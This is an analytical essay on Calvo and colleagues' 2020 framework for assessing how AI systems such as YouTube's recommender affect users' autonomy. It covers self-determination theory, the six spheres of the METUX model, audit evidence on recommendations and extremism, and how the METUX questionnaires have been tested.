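# Rafael A. Calvo's framework for supporting human autonomy in AI systems

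## The 2020 chapter and its definition of autonomy

*Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, a 2020 book chapter by Rafael A. Calvo, Dorian Peters, Karina Vold and Richard M. Ryan, presents a method for examining how a technology affects its users' autonomy. The chapter defines autonomy as acting willingly and in line with one's own goals and values, which is not the same as being independent or in control. The method combines this definition, which comes from psychology, with six levels, or "spheres", at which a technology can support or undermine autonomy. The chapter tries out the method on YouTube's video recommendation software.

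### Authors and forerunners

Calvo holds a chair in engineering design at Imperial College London and works on systems meant to support wellbeing in medicine, mental health and education. Peters works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and experience computers, and now leads research at Cambridge on digital wellbeing and the ethical design of AI interfaces, according to Peters and Calvo's website, Positive Computing. Vold, a philosopher of cognitive science and technology now at the University of Toronto, was then at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Alan Turing Institute. Ryan is a clinical psychologist at Australian Catholic University and one of the two main developers of self-determination theory (SDT), a theory of motivation and wellbeing. The chapter takes its definition of autonomy and its questionnaires from psychology, and its six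 spheres from human-computer interaction. It also draws on philosophy for the idea that deceiving people can damage their autonomy even when they feel fine.

The chapter appeared in *Ethics of Digital Well-Being*, a Springer collection edited by Christopher Burr and Luciano Floridi, but much of its framework comes from earlier work. In 2014 Calvo and Peters, with two colleagues, presented a short paper, *Autonomy in Technology Design*, at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, and distinguished four "spheres of autonomy". In *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) explained that such a division was necessary because "autonomy support" might refer to things with little in common, such as a menu for customising a program and a self-driving car that lets someone with impaired vision do more in daily life. They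 proposed six spheres and built them into the METUX model ("Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience"), which covers all the psychological needs in SDT, not only autonomy.

In the same year, Calvo, Peters and Ryan (2018) turned to AI in *Human Autonomy in AI Systems*, a short input paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies. They introduced the six spheres and applied five of them, all but society, to two systems that profile people automatically. One was Google Scholar, which gathers an academic's publications into a profile that hiring committees may consult. The other was a triage system that reads posts on an Australian mental-health forum and helps moderators decide which need attention. Calvo and his colleagues observed that a designer who cares only about productivity has no reason even to tell people that a system is profiling them. They also said that nobody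 had yet measured the psychological effects of either design.

The input paper's ethical argument was thin. It held that supporting people's psychological needs is the most ethical choice because doing so leads to wellbeing. This doesn't account for someone who feels perfectly well while a system misleads them. The 2020 chapter, co-written with a philosopher, addresses such cases more fully.

The authors declare at the end of the chapter that Google, which owns YouTube, had paid Calvo and Peters for training in wellbeing-supportive design, and that Ryan co-founded Immersyve, a firm that consults on motivation and assesses it. The payments do not seem to have softened the chapter's treatment of YouTube. It connects YouTube's recommendations with radicalisation and compulsive use, though the authors think it unlikely that the developers intended the radicalisation. Ryan's position is arguably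 more relevant, because he helped create SDT and much of the chapter recommends it over other theories.

### The problem in 2019 and the three claims

To most engineers, "autonomy" means a machine's ability to operate without human intervention. In 2019 Calvo and colleagues searched for the word in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library and found that 90 of the 100 most cited papers were about machines. They attribute this to a long habit of equating benefit to humanity with productivity and efficiency. On that view, automation is good because it removes the need for a person, and engineering ethics is mostly about making sure the product works and hurts nobody.

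The 90% figure shows how engineers use the word "autonomy", but it is weaker evidence that they neglected users' autonomy. The search could have missed papers on giving users more say over their software that used words like "control" or "choice" instead. The chapter mentions work on users' autonomy from the 1990s, notably Batya Friedman's 1996 analysis of how a system's capability, complexity, misrepresentations and fluidity affect it. By 2019, professional bodies had also begun to include human autonomy in their AI principles. The criticism that autonomy was neglected therefore applies more to mainstream engineering than to human-computer interaction.

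The authors' second criticism, which is more central to the chapter, concerns business models. An engineer who builds a product to satisfy people's needs can claim to treat them as ends in themselves, as Kant required, only if they endorse and value those needs. On a platform that depends on advertising, the customers are advertisers. The engineer treats users as raw material, turning their data and attention into hours of engagement and user profiles for sale. Manipulative techniques that raise engagement make the company money, and a learning algorithm that optimizes for engagement will tend to find them whether or not anyone intended it to.

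The chapter's three claims follow from this diagnosis. The first is that algorithms that represent the interests of third parties affect people's autonomy, and that people are wrong to regard these algorithms as impartial and rational extensions of themselves. The second is that designing for autonomy is an ethical imperative for responsible AI. The third is that anyone who assesses support for autonomy must look at no fewer than six spheres of experience, or they will miss effects that contradict one another or appear later. The second claim depends most on the definition of autonomy, because if autonomy were only a feeling of willingness, a company could meet its obligation by producing that feeling.

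### Self-determination theory

Edward Deci and Ryan have developed SDT since the 1980s. According to the theory, people need autonomy (the sense of acting willingly), competence (feeling able and effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people) for psychological health. Peters and colleagues count something as a basic need only if it is rewarding in itself, satisfying it leads to flourishing, frustrating it leads to negative experience, and all this holds across cultures and stages of life. They exclude popularity, which another group of design researchers had listed as a need, because they think people want it for the relatedness and competence it brings.

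Most theories of motivation, as Deci and Ryan (2008) point out, measure its amount and assume that more is better. SDT sorts motivation by kind, along a line from controlled to autonomous:

- At the controlled end, a person acts for a reward or to escape a penalty, like an employee who installs a video-chat program because the boss insists.
- A little further along, the pressure comes from inside. Someone walks round the block at midnight because the step counter stands at 9,200 and stopping there would feel like failure. SDT calls this introjection.
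- Then come goals that a person has accepted as important, and beyond them goals that fit with everything else the person values. The activity may still be dull.
- At the autonomous end is intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable.

Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, count both intrinsic motivation and well-internalised extrinsic motivation as autonomous. A patient who dislikes exercise but does it for the sake of her heart can therefore act with full autonomy. This is useful for judging software, because people use most software for some further purpose rather than for fun.

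The chapter describes a study of fitness trackers that illustrates the difference between the amount and the kind of motivation. Kerner and Goodyear (2017) followed adolescents who wore the devices for eight weeks and found that their need satisfaction and autonomous motivation both fell significantly. In focus groups, the wearers described a short-lived increase in motivation driven by competition, guilt and internal pressure. A designer who counted steps in the first two weeks would have judged the trackers a success. Some of the later fall may be the novelty wearing off, but the guilt and pressure are what SDT predicts from introjection.

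Calvo and colleagues report that people who experience more autonomy at work, in class, in treatment or in sport persist longer, perform better and feel better. Some of the evidence is experimental. Peters and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 128 studies in which rewards for taking part in a task, finishing it or doing it well reduced intrinsic motivation, while positive feedback increased interest.

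This definition places actions on a line from controlled to willing, so it doesn't measure whether a person acts alone. People can depend on others willingly or under duress, and they can also have independence forced on them. Calvo and colleagues give the example of someone with collectivist values who autonomously follows rules that put the group above the self, because she endorses them. The same distinction applies to software. A traveller who gladly lets a navigation app choose the route keeps her autonomy even though she gives up control. If a health service requires a patient to manage his own records through an online portal, he gains control but may lose autonomy if he would rather have left the job to the clinic. Simply adding settings and choices would be the wrong design response in both cases.

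The chapter could have used other theories of wellbeing. In *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being*, the introduction to the collection, Burr and Floridi (2020) divide the psychological theories into hedonic ones, which define wellbeing as pleasure or happiness, and eudaimonic ones, which define it as realising one's potential. They class SDT as eudaimonic. Psychologists disagree about whether autonomy is a component of wellbeing. Carol Ryff includes it in her list of six factors, but Huppert and So (2013) do not include it in their list of ten.

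Calvo and colleagues defend their choice of SDT partly because, they say, it has the largest body of evidence in psychology on autonomy, needs and wellbeing, including studies in many countries. The theory is also concrete enough to guide design without being tied to one culture. It comes with tested questionnaires, and its scale of motivation has helped explain why people adopt technologies and why video games engage them so strongly. Calvo and colleagues put the most stress on SDT's usefulness at any level of detail. A researcher can ask whether a single button makes people feel controlled and ask much the same about their lives as a whole, whereas quality-of-life measures from economics apply only to the whole life.

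That last reason seems the strongest, because it concerns a feature that the theory plainly has and this framework needs. The argument from evidence has a gap. Decades of results from schools and clinics show that autonomy matters there, but Calvo and his co-authors acknowledge that evidence was "still emerging" that designers make better products when they translate psychological theories into design.

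### What the chapter takes from Mill, Kant and Frankfurt

SDT explains why a lack of autonomy is bad for people, but not why anyone has a duty to respect autonomy. The authors turn to philosophy for that, but decline to settle its disputes over what autonomy is.

John Stuart Mill never used the word "autonomy" in *On Liberty* (1859), but he defended living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not, in the philosopher John Christman's summary, "the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". Mill saw this capacity as part of wellbeing itself, which fits well with SDT. He also argued that if individuals have a right to direct their own lives, others have an obligation not to interfere unduly with their decisions. This obligation might extend to people who design software.

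Kant's conception is further from psychology, because he thought that morality and all practical reasoning presuppose rational autonomy, so no survey could establish or refute it. Calvo and colleagues, who rely on Thomas Hill's reading of Kant, adopt little of this theory. They use his recognition that outside forces, including deception and manipulation as well as physical force and threats, can illegitimately restrict a person's autonomy. Kant also thought autonomy requires cognitive capacities that young children lack, whereas SDT treats autonomy as a need at every stage of development. The chapter does not address this difference.

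The idea of reflective endorsement comes from Harry Frankfurt, who argued in a 1971 paper that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. If he gives in to it, he does not act on a will of his own choosing. The chapter uses similar cases, such as someone who cannot put down a phone. It also concludes from the same idea that "technologies that obscure relevant considerations compromise autonomy". This does not follow from Frankfurt's account alone, because the account concerns whether a person's desires are in harmony, and a misinformed person's desires can be. The conclusion needs the further premise that endorsement counts only when the person knows the relevant facts.

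### Three conditions and two viewers

Calvo and colleagues draw on these materials for a working definition of human autonomy within a technology. It has three conditions: a feeling of willingness, volition and endorsement; the absence of pressure, compulsion or the feeling of being controlled; and the absence of deception or deliberate misinformation. They say the definition is not complete or sufficient for putting autonomy into practice in AI systems, but offer it as a foundation that covers many of the main tensions.

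The condition about pressure rules out heteronomy, which in SDT means acting from outer or inner pressure that one experiences as controlling. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) describes heteronomy as regulation without self-endorsement. An online service that makes people click through unwanted pages exerts mild outer pressure. Inner pressure is harder to spot, because a person who opens an app forty times a day looks as if they enjoy it. Calvo and his co-authors treat remarks such as "I can't help it" as a sign of inner pressure, and they cite research on the fear of missing out, the compulsion to keep checking social media. Przybylski and colleagues found in 2013 that this fear was higher among heavy users and was associated with lower feelings of autonomy and lower mood. These findings are correlations, so unhappiness may also lead people to check more.

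People in such cases can at least feel the trouble, but they may not notice when they are deceived. Suppose two people spend an evening watching the same recommended political videos. Both enjoy it, neither feels pushed, and either would say that this is how they want to spend the evening. One knows that the software selects videos predicted to keep her watching, and that the thousands of likes under each video came mainly from people the software had picked as likely to approve. The other believes the videos and likes are a fair sample of public opinion.

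The two viewers are equally willing and feel equally free of pressure, so they would score the same on a questionnaire about their experience. If the second viewer has less autonomy, it is because of something he does not know and so cannot report. Peters and colleagues had called the basic needs "always safe targets for design", arguing that nobody can feel too willing. That may be true of the feeling, but it is unsafe as a rule for designers, since a system could make the second viewer even more willing by misleading him further.

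Calvo and colleagues recognise that an unaware YouTube user is "likely to feel highly autonomous during the interaction", even though the misrepresentation may violate his autonomy on most of the philosophical views they discuss. They connect the two by asking how the same user would respond if he were informed. Their definition allows for this because it counts an action as autonomous if the self endorses *or would endorse* it. If someone told the viewer about the manipulation, they argue, he would probably become more conscious of other information that conflicts with what he has seen. His present willingness depends on his not knowing about it. There is some support for this approach in SDT, since Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) describe autonomous action as willing engagement "with awareness and congruence". It is less clear whether this awareness includes facts about a ranking algorithm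 as well as one's own motives and values.

Philosophers of wellbeing have made a similar revision to the view that it is good for people to get what they desire. That view implies that it is good for people to get things they want only out of ignorance, which seems wrong. Burr and Floridi explain that some of its defenders therefore count only informed desires, those a person holds after rational deliberation and on relevant evidence. Asking about the informed user is reasonable, and probably the best option for a theory that starts from felt experience, but it leaves much unsettled.

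The informed standard can contradict the condition about deception. If the second viewer learns how the software works, doesn't mind, and keeps watching, he was autonomous all along by that standard. But if the software deceived him, he was not autonomous under the working definition, which separately requires the absence of deception. One could reply that deceiving him was wrong even though it did not reduce his autonomy, which is close to Mill's point about what people owe one another. The chapter does not separate the question of whether deception is wrong from the question of whether it reduces autonomy.

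He also may not have been deceived. The condition covers deception and deliberate misinformation, and a company that never explains its rankings may have told no lies. Calvo and colleagues concede that human intentions are hard to prove, and they suggest looking at the algorithm's explicit goal, such as maximising engagement, which somebody has to state mathematically. This makes the system easier to investigate, but maximising engagement is different from aiming to mislead, and an investigator who found that goal in the code would still have to show that it led to false impressions. Elsewhere in the chapter, they apply a broader standard than the condition they list, and it would cover the company's silence. Under that standard, undisclosed use of people's data compromises their autonomy, especially where the information might have changed their choices.

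Whether an informed viewer endorses the videos may depend on how much he is told and how watching them has already changed him. He might learn only that software chose the videos, or also what it was optimising, who paid, and what it left out, and his answer could change with each addition. If he has watched such videos for a year, they may have shaped the values by which he now judges them. Calvo and his co-authors worry that filtered recommendations lead people to support movements they would not otherwise endorse. A viewer influenced in this way might learn everything about the algorithm and still approve of it. The idea of informed endorsement gives no guidance on whether to count his present view or the one he would have held a year earlier.

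A researcher could test some of this by explaining to one group of viewers how the software had picked their videos, leaving another group uninformed, and comparing how willing each group felt and what it went on to watch. The chapter reports no such experiment and offers only argument for its prediction about what an informed user would notice.

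## Six levels of experience, applied to YouTube

### Whose goal the algorithm serves

Calvo and colleagues suggest that an informed viewer would mainly learn whose interests YouTube's recommendations serve. Advertisers are the paying customers, so they argue that the company needs to look after viewers only as far as this helps it look after advertisers. The interests of the two groups often agree, as when someone finds a good cookery lesson and also sees an advertisement. They conflict when a misleading headline or an automatic next video keeps people watching longer than they would have liked. An algorithm that maximises engagement doesn't distinguish between these cases, because viewing time goes up in both.

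The authors suggest that developers might overlook a harmful effect if the system did well by other measures. This is one reason to examine the algorithm's stated goal instead of anyone's motives. Someone who knows that the goal is engagement can ask how the software might achieve it and how that would affect users. For example, they can ask what happens to people's autonomy if the software raises engagement by showing them a narrower range of videos. Only people who can find out the goal can start this way, and somebody still has to measure whether the software narrows what people see.

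The chapter's main example assumes that YouTube's recommendations become more extreme. A person likes a video with slightly racist content. The software recommends more, some of it more openly racist, because extreme and emotional headlines hold attention. Before long, one extreme view fills most of the recommendations and seems to be what everyone thinks. The software affects uploaders too. Few people would hand out racist flyers on a busy pavement, where passers-by might object, but someone who posts a racist video can expect a mostly friendly audience.

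Calvo and his co-authors conclude that seeing both the benefit and the harm of this arrangement requires looking at several levels of experience. One could defend it on grounds of autonomy, because uploaders post what they like and the people they would offend seldom see it. They reply that this defence considers only individuals choosing among the options on a screen. YouTube cannot show every video, so it has to decide which options people get, and those decisions have effects beyond the platform.

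### From adoption to society

The six spheres run from a person's first contact with a technology to its effects on people who never use it. The chapter has a table of examples for YouTube, from which these are taken:

| Sphere | Question | Support for autonomy | Compromise of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | How willingly do people take up the technology? | Most people choose YouTube for entertainment or learning | Video makers may feel forced to use it because it dominates the market |
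| Interface | How do the controls affect autonomy? | "Skip ad" and "10 seconds back" buttons | Autoplay runs unless the user turns it off |
| Task | How do the separate activities it offers affect autonomy? | Liking and subscribing let people customise what they see | Clickbait leads people to do things they did not intend |
| Behaviour | How does it affect autonomy in the wider activity it supports? | People can educate themselves or share their work | Techniques for raising engagement increase the risk of overuse |
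| Life | How does it affect autonomy in a person's life overall? | More opportunities for education and flexible work | Some users become radicalised |
| Society | How does it affect autonomy beyond its users? | People can find others like themselves and organise | Disinformation spreads quickly and can influence politics |

Peters and colleagues define adoption as the period from when someone first hears of a product until they have acquired it and used it once. Someone studying this stage would ask where any pressure to join comes from, whether the company is open about the risks, and whether cost or region keeps some people out.

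The interface sphere covers buttons, menus and other controls. Autoplay belongs here because it chooses the next video and starts it without checking that the viewer wants it. Calvo and his co-authors accept that some viewers may benefit, but they object that people have to opt out of autoplay instead of being asked to opt in.

A task is a single activity, such as searching, liking or uploading. The authors borrow a list of four ways software can influence people at this level: coercion, deception, nudging, and trading, where the software offers options that suit both its goals and the user's. Coercion does not always destroy autonomy as they define it. A viewer who has to sit through an advertisement may endorse this in exchange for free videos, and designers can encourage that endorsement by explaining why the advertisement is there.

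Tasks add up to a behaviour, such as learning or entertaining oneself. In the chapter's example, a student opens YouTube to watch a lecture for a course, but a recommendation catches his eye and he forgets the lecture. Nothing forces him to switch, but the software redirects his attention without his noticing, and the authors follow William James in treating attention as essential to the will.

The life sphere concerns a person's autonomy as a whole. A technology can do well in every narrower sphere without affecting this one. Peters and her co-authors mention a superbly designed egg timer, which might make someone feel more capable as a cook without changing how satisfied they are with life. YouTube can have larger effects. It can help one person earn a living and lead another to take up yoga, but a third person may be unable to stop watching, and a vulnerable teenager may find videos that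 promote anorexia.

The society level includes people who do not use the technology at all. For example, someone may choose and enjoy a smartphone whose gold parts come from abusive labour.

The like button shows why it is useful to separate these levels. At the task level, it gives the viewer a say in what she sees, and a study of the button alone would find only this benefit. But her likes also help the software narrow her later recommendations, and they add to a count that may mislead other people about how popular a view is.

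### Are there six?

Calvo and colleagues claim that an analysis needs "at least six" spheres. The YouTube case shows that it needs more than one, but not that six is the right number. Peters and colleagues began with four (interface, task, behaviour and life) and added adoption, which comes before use, and society, which extends beyond the user. By the same reasoning, one could add a seventh for leaving a technology, since people can feel as much pressure to stay on a platform as to join it.

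The sorting of examples is also inconsistent. Unskippable advertisements are under interface in the table but under task in the text, and overuse is under behaviour in the table but under life in the text. The spheres also don't capture some differences that matter for YouTube. Under adoption, for instance, the support for autonomy concerns viewers and the compromise of it concerns people who publish videos, so no single person necessarily experiences the conflict.

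Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, object that METUX gives no clear basis for dividing up autonomy by spheres. They reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction published between 1990 and 2022, and derived their own categories by coding passages from 77 of them. They arrived at four distinctions:

- Some papers ask whether users make decisions and carry them out. Others ask whether the outcome fits users' values, or whether the technology changes those values.
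- Some study how free people feel, and others what they are materially able to do. Only 33 papers discussed both.
- The period in question may be a few seconds, an episode of up to a few hours, or days and longer.
- Some papers emphasise independence from other people, and others emphasise relying on them.

The contrast between feeling and material ability is especially useful for YouTube. A viewer who does not know how the software selects videos may feel free in every sphere he experiences directly, even though the selection has limited what he can find. The spheres do not prompt an enquirer to look for this gap. They also do not distinguish a video that suits a viewer's values from one that gradually changes them, which is the same problem that informed endorsement had.

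The review also supports the spheres' main purpose. Only 41 of the 161 papers discussed autonomy or agency both in short episodes and over longer periods, so researchers tend to look at one level at a time. Bennett and colleagues also describe three papers in which a restriction at one level increased freedom at another, for example when people blocked their own access to distracting sites to pursue longer-term goals. They consider the spheres less fine-grained than their own four distinctions, but accept that a single dimension may sometimes be enough or even preferable.

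The 2018 METUX paper partly answers this by saying that the boundaries between spheres are only conceptual and that the spheres overlap, a point the chapter repeats. The spheres are meant to organise an enquiry so that it catches contradictory effects. This explains why overuse can reasonably appear in two places, but it also weakens the claim about the number of spheres. If the spheres are a checklist, their value lies in helping people notice effects they would otherwise miss, and a list of five or eight might do that just as well.

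### Can a nation have autonomy?

In the 2018 model, the society sphere covered a technology's effects on societal wellbeing. In the chapter, it covers effects on autonomy instead. Calvo and his co-authors say this requires a relational conception of autonomy, in which a person's autonomy depends partly on social relationships and conditions. They say that when a technology harms a child, the parent's autonomy suffers as well. They add that biased algorithms may affect the autonomy of a segment of society, and that fake news may threaten "national autonomy".

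The parent's case fits their definition fairly well, because the technology interferes with a goal the parent endorses, caring for the child. But a nation doesn't feel willing or unwilling, and it can't endorse an action as a person does. Relational autonomy doesn't solve this, since it explains how social conditions affect the autonomy of individuals. "National autonomy" is closer to the Ancient Greek use of the word for self-governing city-states, which the chapter mentions before turning to individuals.

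One could restate the claim in terms of individuals. Disinformation might lead many citizens to support policies they would reject if they knew the facts, so each of them would lack informed endorsement. This version fits the definition, but it leaves out the citizen who saw through the disinformation and has to live with the result of the vote. She is governed by laws she does not endorse, but so is everyone who loses a fair election. Explaining what is wrong in her case would require a theory of democratic legitimacy, which the paper's definition of autonomy does not supply.

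### Evidence on recommendations and extremism

Some research from the time supported the chapter's account of YouTube. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) found that after someone clicked on a conspiracy video, the algorithm was highly likely to recommend another, though this likelihood was falling. YouTube claimed that changes to its system had halved the time people spent watching recommended "borderline" videos.

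Later audits had conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two of them. One found a filter-bubble effect, especially for right-leaning users. The other, which covered nine political topics in Germany, found that YouTube increasingly recommended popular and mainstream videos over radical ones. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, reports on a study whose co-author Manoel Ribeiro said that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do.

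An audit shows what the software recommends, but not how it changes people's opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. The researchers varied how partisan the recommendations were. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The recommendations substantially changed what people watched but had little effect on their political attitudes. This is good evidence against rapid radicalisation, but weaker evidence against change over months, which is closer to the risk described in the chapter.

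In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) covered a longer period. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how far they would support illegal or violent action for their views on issues such as abortion and immigration. They then compared the viewing histories of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with those of 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The group that became more extreme watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language.

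However, the anger in that group's videos fell by about 31% between the first and last quarters of the year, while it rose by 11% in the stable group's. If the software had been leading people to ever angrier videos, one would expect the opposite. The study recorded what people watched, not what YouTube recommended, so it doesn't show how they came to the videos. Chandio and Nithyanand also found that what channels produced drove viewing more than viewers' demand drove production, which suggests that video makers deserve as much attention as the algorithm.

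*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit, studied YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. In over 12,000 sessions, a bot with no viewing history opened the section, picked a video at random and let autoplay choose the next four. The researchers collected 1.31 million recommendations and labelled the 1,000 most frequent sources, which accounted for about 90% of the recommendations.

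Far-left and far-right politicians and other figures dominated the political recommendations from the first step. The regression data contain about 88,000 recommendations for the far left and 15,000 for the far right, but only 436 for the moderate left, 334 for the centre and 249 for the moderate right. Elsewhere the paper gives totals of 444,116 and 150,927 for the two extremes, which cannot be right if all creators native to YouTube received about 303,000, as it also states. Autoplay sustained the imbalance without greatly increasing it. It had a clearer effect on the type of source. Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations for established news outlets fell by 28.6%, and those for YouTube's own creators rose by 27.5%.

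These bots had no history or preferences, so the imbalance cannot be a filter bubble built from a user's past choices. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect which videos were available, because they did not compare the recommendations with all the political videos on the site. Only five of the channels they labelled belonged to the moderate left and two to the centre. A prolific campaigner such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon could receive many recommendations by posting a lot of popular videos. Even so, the audit supports the chapter's point that YouTube has to choose people's options for them and does not do so neutrally.

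### If the radicalisation effect is small

This evidence gives little support to the idea that recommendations commonly turn ordinary viewers into extremists. The life-level entry on radicalisation may hold for some people, but the chapter needs better evidence for its broader suggestion that filter bubbles lead people into movements they would not otherwise endorse. A small average effect could still matter on a platform this large. Paul's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* quotes researchers who warn that even low levels of amplification can do damage across YouTube's user base, which includes about 247 million Americans.

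Other parts of the analysis do not depend on radicalisation. The recommendations in Liu's experiments changed what participants watched, though not their opinions, and the chapter is about whether people's actions are their own. A viewer who takes the number of likes as a fair measure of public opinion is mistaken even if he never adopts the view in the video. The student who sits down to watch a lecture and spends an hour on something else has a problem whatever the politics of the videos.

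The framework's account of YouTube's controls is based on the site as it was in about 2019. Autoplay still ran without any action from the user in 2022, since Figeac's bots moved from one video to the next without clicking. By 2026 autoplay was part of a court case. In March a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by YouTube and Meta was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and YouTube appealed in July.

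Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they said could lead to longer and less intentional use. This is close to the chapter's argument about interface and behaviour, but the lawyers also had a legal reason to focus on design, because American law protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The jury ruled on negligence and harm, and its verdict does not isolate the effect of autoplay. In November, YouTube was finalising a settlement with American school districts over similar claims, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). The settlement could cost $3 billion, according to Campbell's *YouTube could pay $3 billion to settle social media addiction lawsuits* (2026), but it would not establish that the claims were true.

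European regulators have looked more closely at the design itself, though their findings concern TikTok. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In November the Commission also found, provisionally, that the company had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of its recommender showing people one harmful video after another, on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that this has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

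## Measuring autonomy at each level

The Commission's phrase "autopilot mode" describes an effect on TikTok's users, so testing the claim requires finding out how they experience the app. METUX includes questionnaires for this purpose. The official page for them, the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *METUX Scales*, lists five, one each for adoption, interface, task, behaviour and life.

### A questionnaire for each sphere

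The *Autonomy and Competence in Technology Adoption Questionnaire (ACTA)* is used for the adoption sphere. It lists 12 possible reasons for starting to use a technology, and people rate how true each one is for them. Six are controlled reasons, such as "I am required to use it" or "I feel pressured to use it", and six are autonomous, such as expecting the technology to be fun or to help with something important. The researcher averages each set of six. Two further items measure how confident people are that they can use the technology.

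Researchers using similar questionnaires have sometimes subtracted the controlled score from the autonomous score to get a single index, which loses information. A video maker who loves YouTube but also feels forced to use it might score 5 on both, giving an index of 0. Someone with little reason of either kind to join might score 2 on both and also get 0.

The other four questionnaires are the TENS scales ("Technology-based Experience of Need Satisfaction"). The researcher writes the name of the product into each item, along with the task or behaviour where necessary. The sample items below come from Burnell, Peters and colleagues' *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction* (2023), with YouTube in place of Facebook:

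| Sphere | Autonomy satisfaction | Autonomy frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | I can customize YouTube to suit my needs | YouTube does not let me use it in the ways I want to |
| Task (finding videos) | YouTube provides me with different options for finding videos | YouTube does not provide me with enough choice over how I find videos |
| Behaviour (learning) | YouTube provides me with different options for learning | YouTube does not provide me with enough choice over how I learn |
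| Life | YouTube gives me more freedom to do what really interests me | YouTube makes it harder to find time to pursue what matters to me |

People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and a subscale's score is the mean of its items. The life, behaviour and task scales each have six subscales, two for each need. One measures satisfaction of the need and the other measures frustration. The interface scale has four subscales because it omits relatedness, since buttons and menus seldom make people feel closer to one another.

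Scoring satisfaction and frustration separately lets the scales show a conflict. Suppose a user scores 6 for autonomy satisfaction at the interface and 5 for autonomy frustration in life. She likes the controls, but the product is crowding out things she cares about. Reversing the 5 to a 3 and averaging it with the 6 would give a single score of 4.5, slightly above the middle of the scale. A lukewarm user who scores 4.5 for satisfaction and 3.5 for frustration would get the same result.

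For society, Peters and colleagues suggest only general population measures such as the Flourishing Scale, in which people rate eight statements like "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life". Such a survey could show that wellbeing in a country had fallen, but not that YouTube was responsible. It also doesn't measure autonomy, which the 2020 chapter says the society sphere is about. Peters and colleagues therefore offer no instrument for testing the chapter's broadest claims, such as the one about "national autonomy".

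### Early tests of the scales

Peters and colleagues tested the ACTA and the first three TENS scales in 2018. They had no scale for behaviour yet, and recommended existing questionnaires on particular activities such as exercise. They recruited 400 people, 100 for each of four technologies: Facebook, Google Docs, a music streaming service and a fitness band. They checked reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers within a subscale correlate. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The alphas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, and those for autonomy were 0.67 at the interface, 0.76 for tasks and 0.80 for life.

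Autonomy at the interface correlated on average at 0.52 with autonomy in tasks and 0.61 with autonomy in life. Peters and colleagues took this to mean that the spheres are related but distinct. It could also mean that people who like a product rate everything about it favourably. These first scales did not separate satisfaction from frustration, so they could not identify a person who felt both.

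In *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education*, Jeno, Diseth and Grytnes (2021) gave the interface and task scales to 426 students, about half of them in Norway. Each student chose a digital tool they used for learning and rated it for autonomy and competence. The researchers checked whether the items grouped together as the theory predicts, and several did not. The negatively worded items caused most of the problems. Two of them had so little in common with the rest of the interface autonomy subscale that the researchers dropped them. Even after the revisions, measurement error accounted for more of the variation in answers than the items' shared meaning did in three of the four subscales, including both for autonomy.

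Reversed items often perform poorly in questionnaires because people misread them. But the pattern is also consistent with frustration being more than a lack of satisfaction, in which case the scales needed separate items for it.

The results for the model were mixed. Students who felt autonomous and competent using a tool's interface tended to feel the same way in their learning tasks, as METUX predicts. Feeling competent in the tasks was associated with higher wellbeing, but feeling autonomous was not. Neither was associated with how much students thought they had learned once the researchers accounted for both. Jeno and colleagues concluded that the scales needed more work before anyone used the model to design educational tools.

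### Facebook, TikTok, Blackboard and Moodle

Burnell and colleagues tried to fix these problems. Three of the four authors had created METUX, so the test was not independent, but they preregistered both studies and published the data. They wrote separate items for satisfaction and frustration and added the scale for behaviour. The final samples were 353 people in the first study and 1,221 in the second, a total of 1,574, although the paper's abstract gives 1,521.

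The first study covered Facebook and university learning platforms. The items grouped as expected, except that competence satisfaction and frustration partly merged for the task of sharing photos on Facebook. The second study covered Facebook, TikTok and two learning platforms, Blackboard and Moodle, with about 300 users each. All the subscales now had alphas above 0.75. The authors cut each subscale to three items, which reduced the full set from 116 to 66. The short versions fitted the expected structure well, apart from the interface scale, whose error of fit was slightly above the usual limit.

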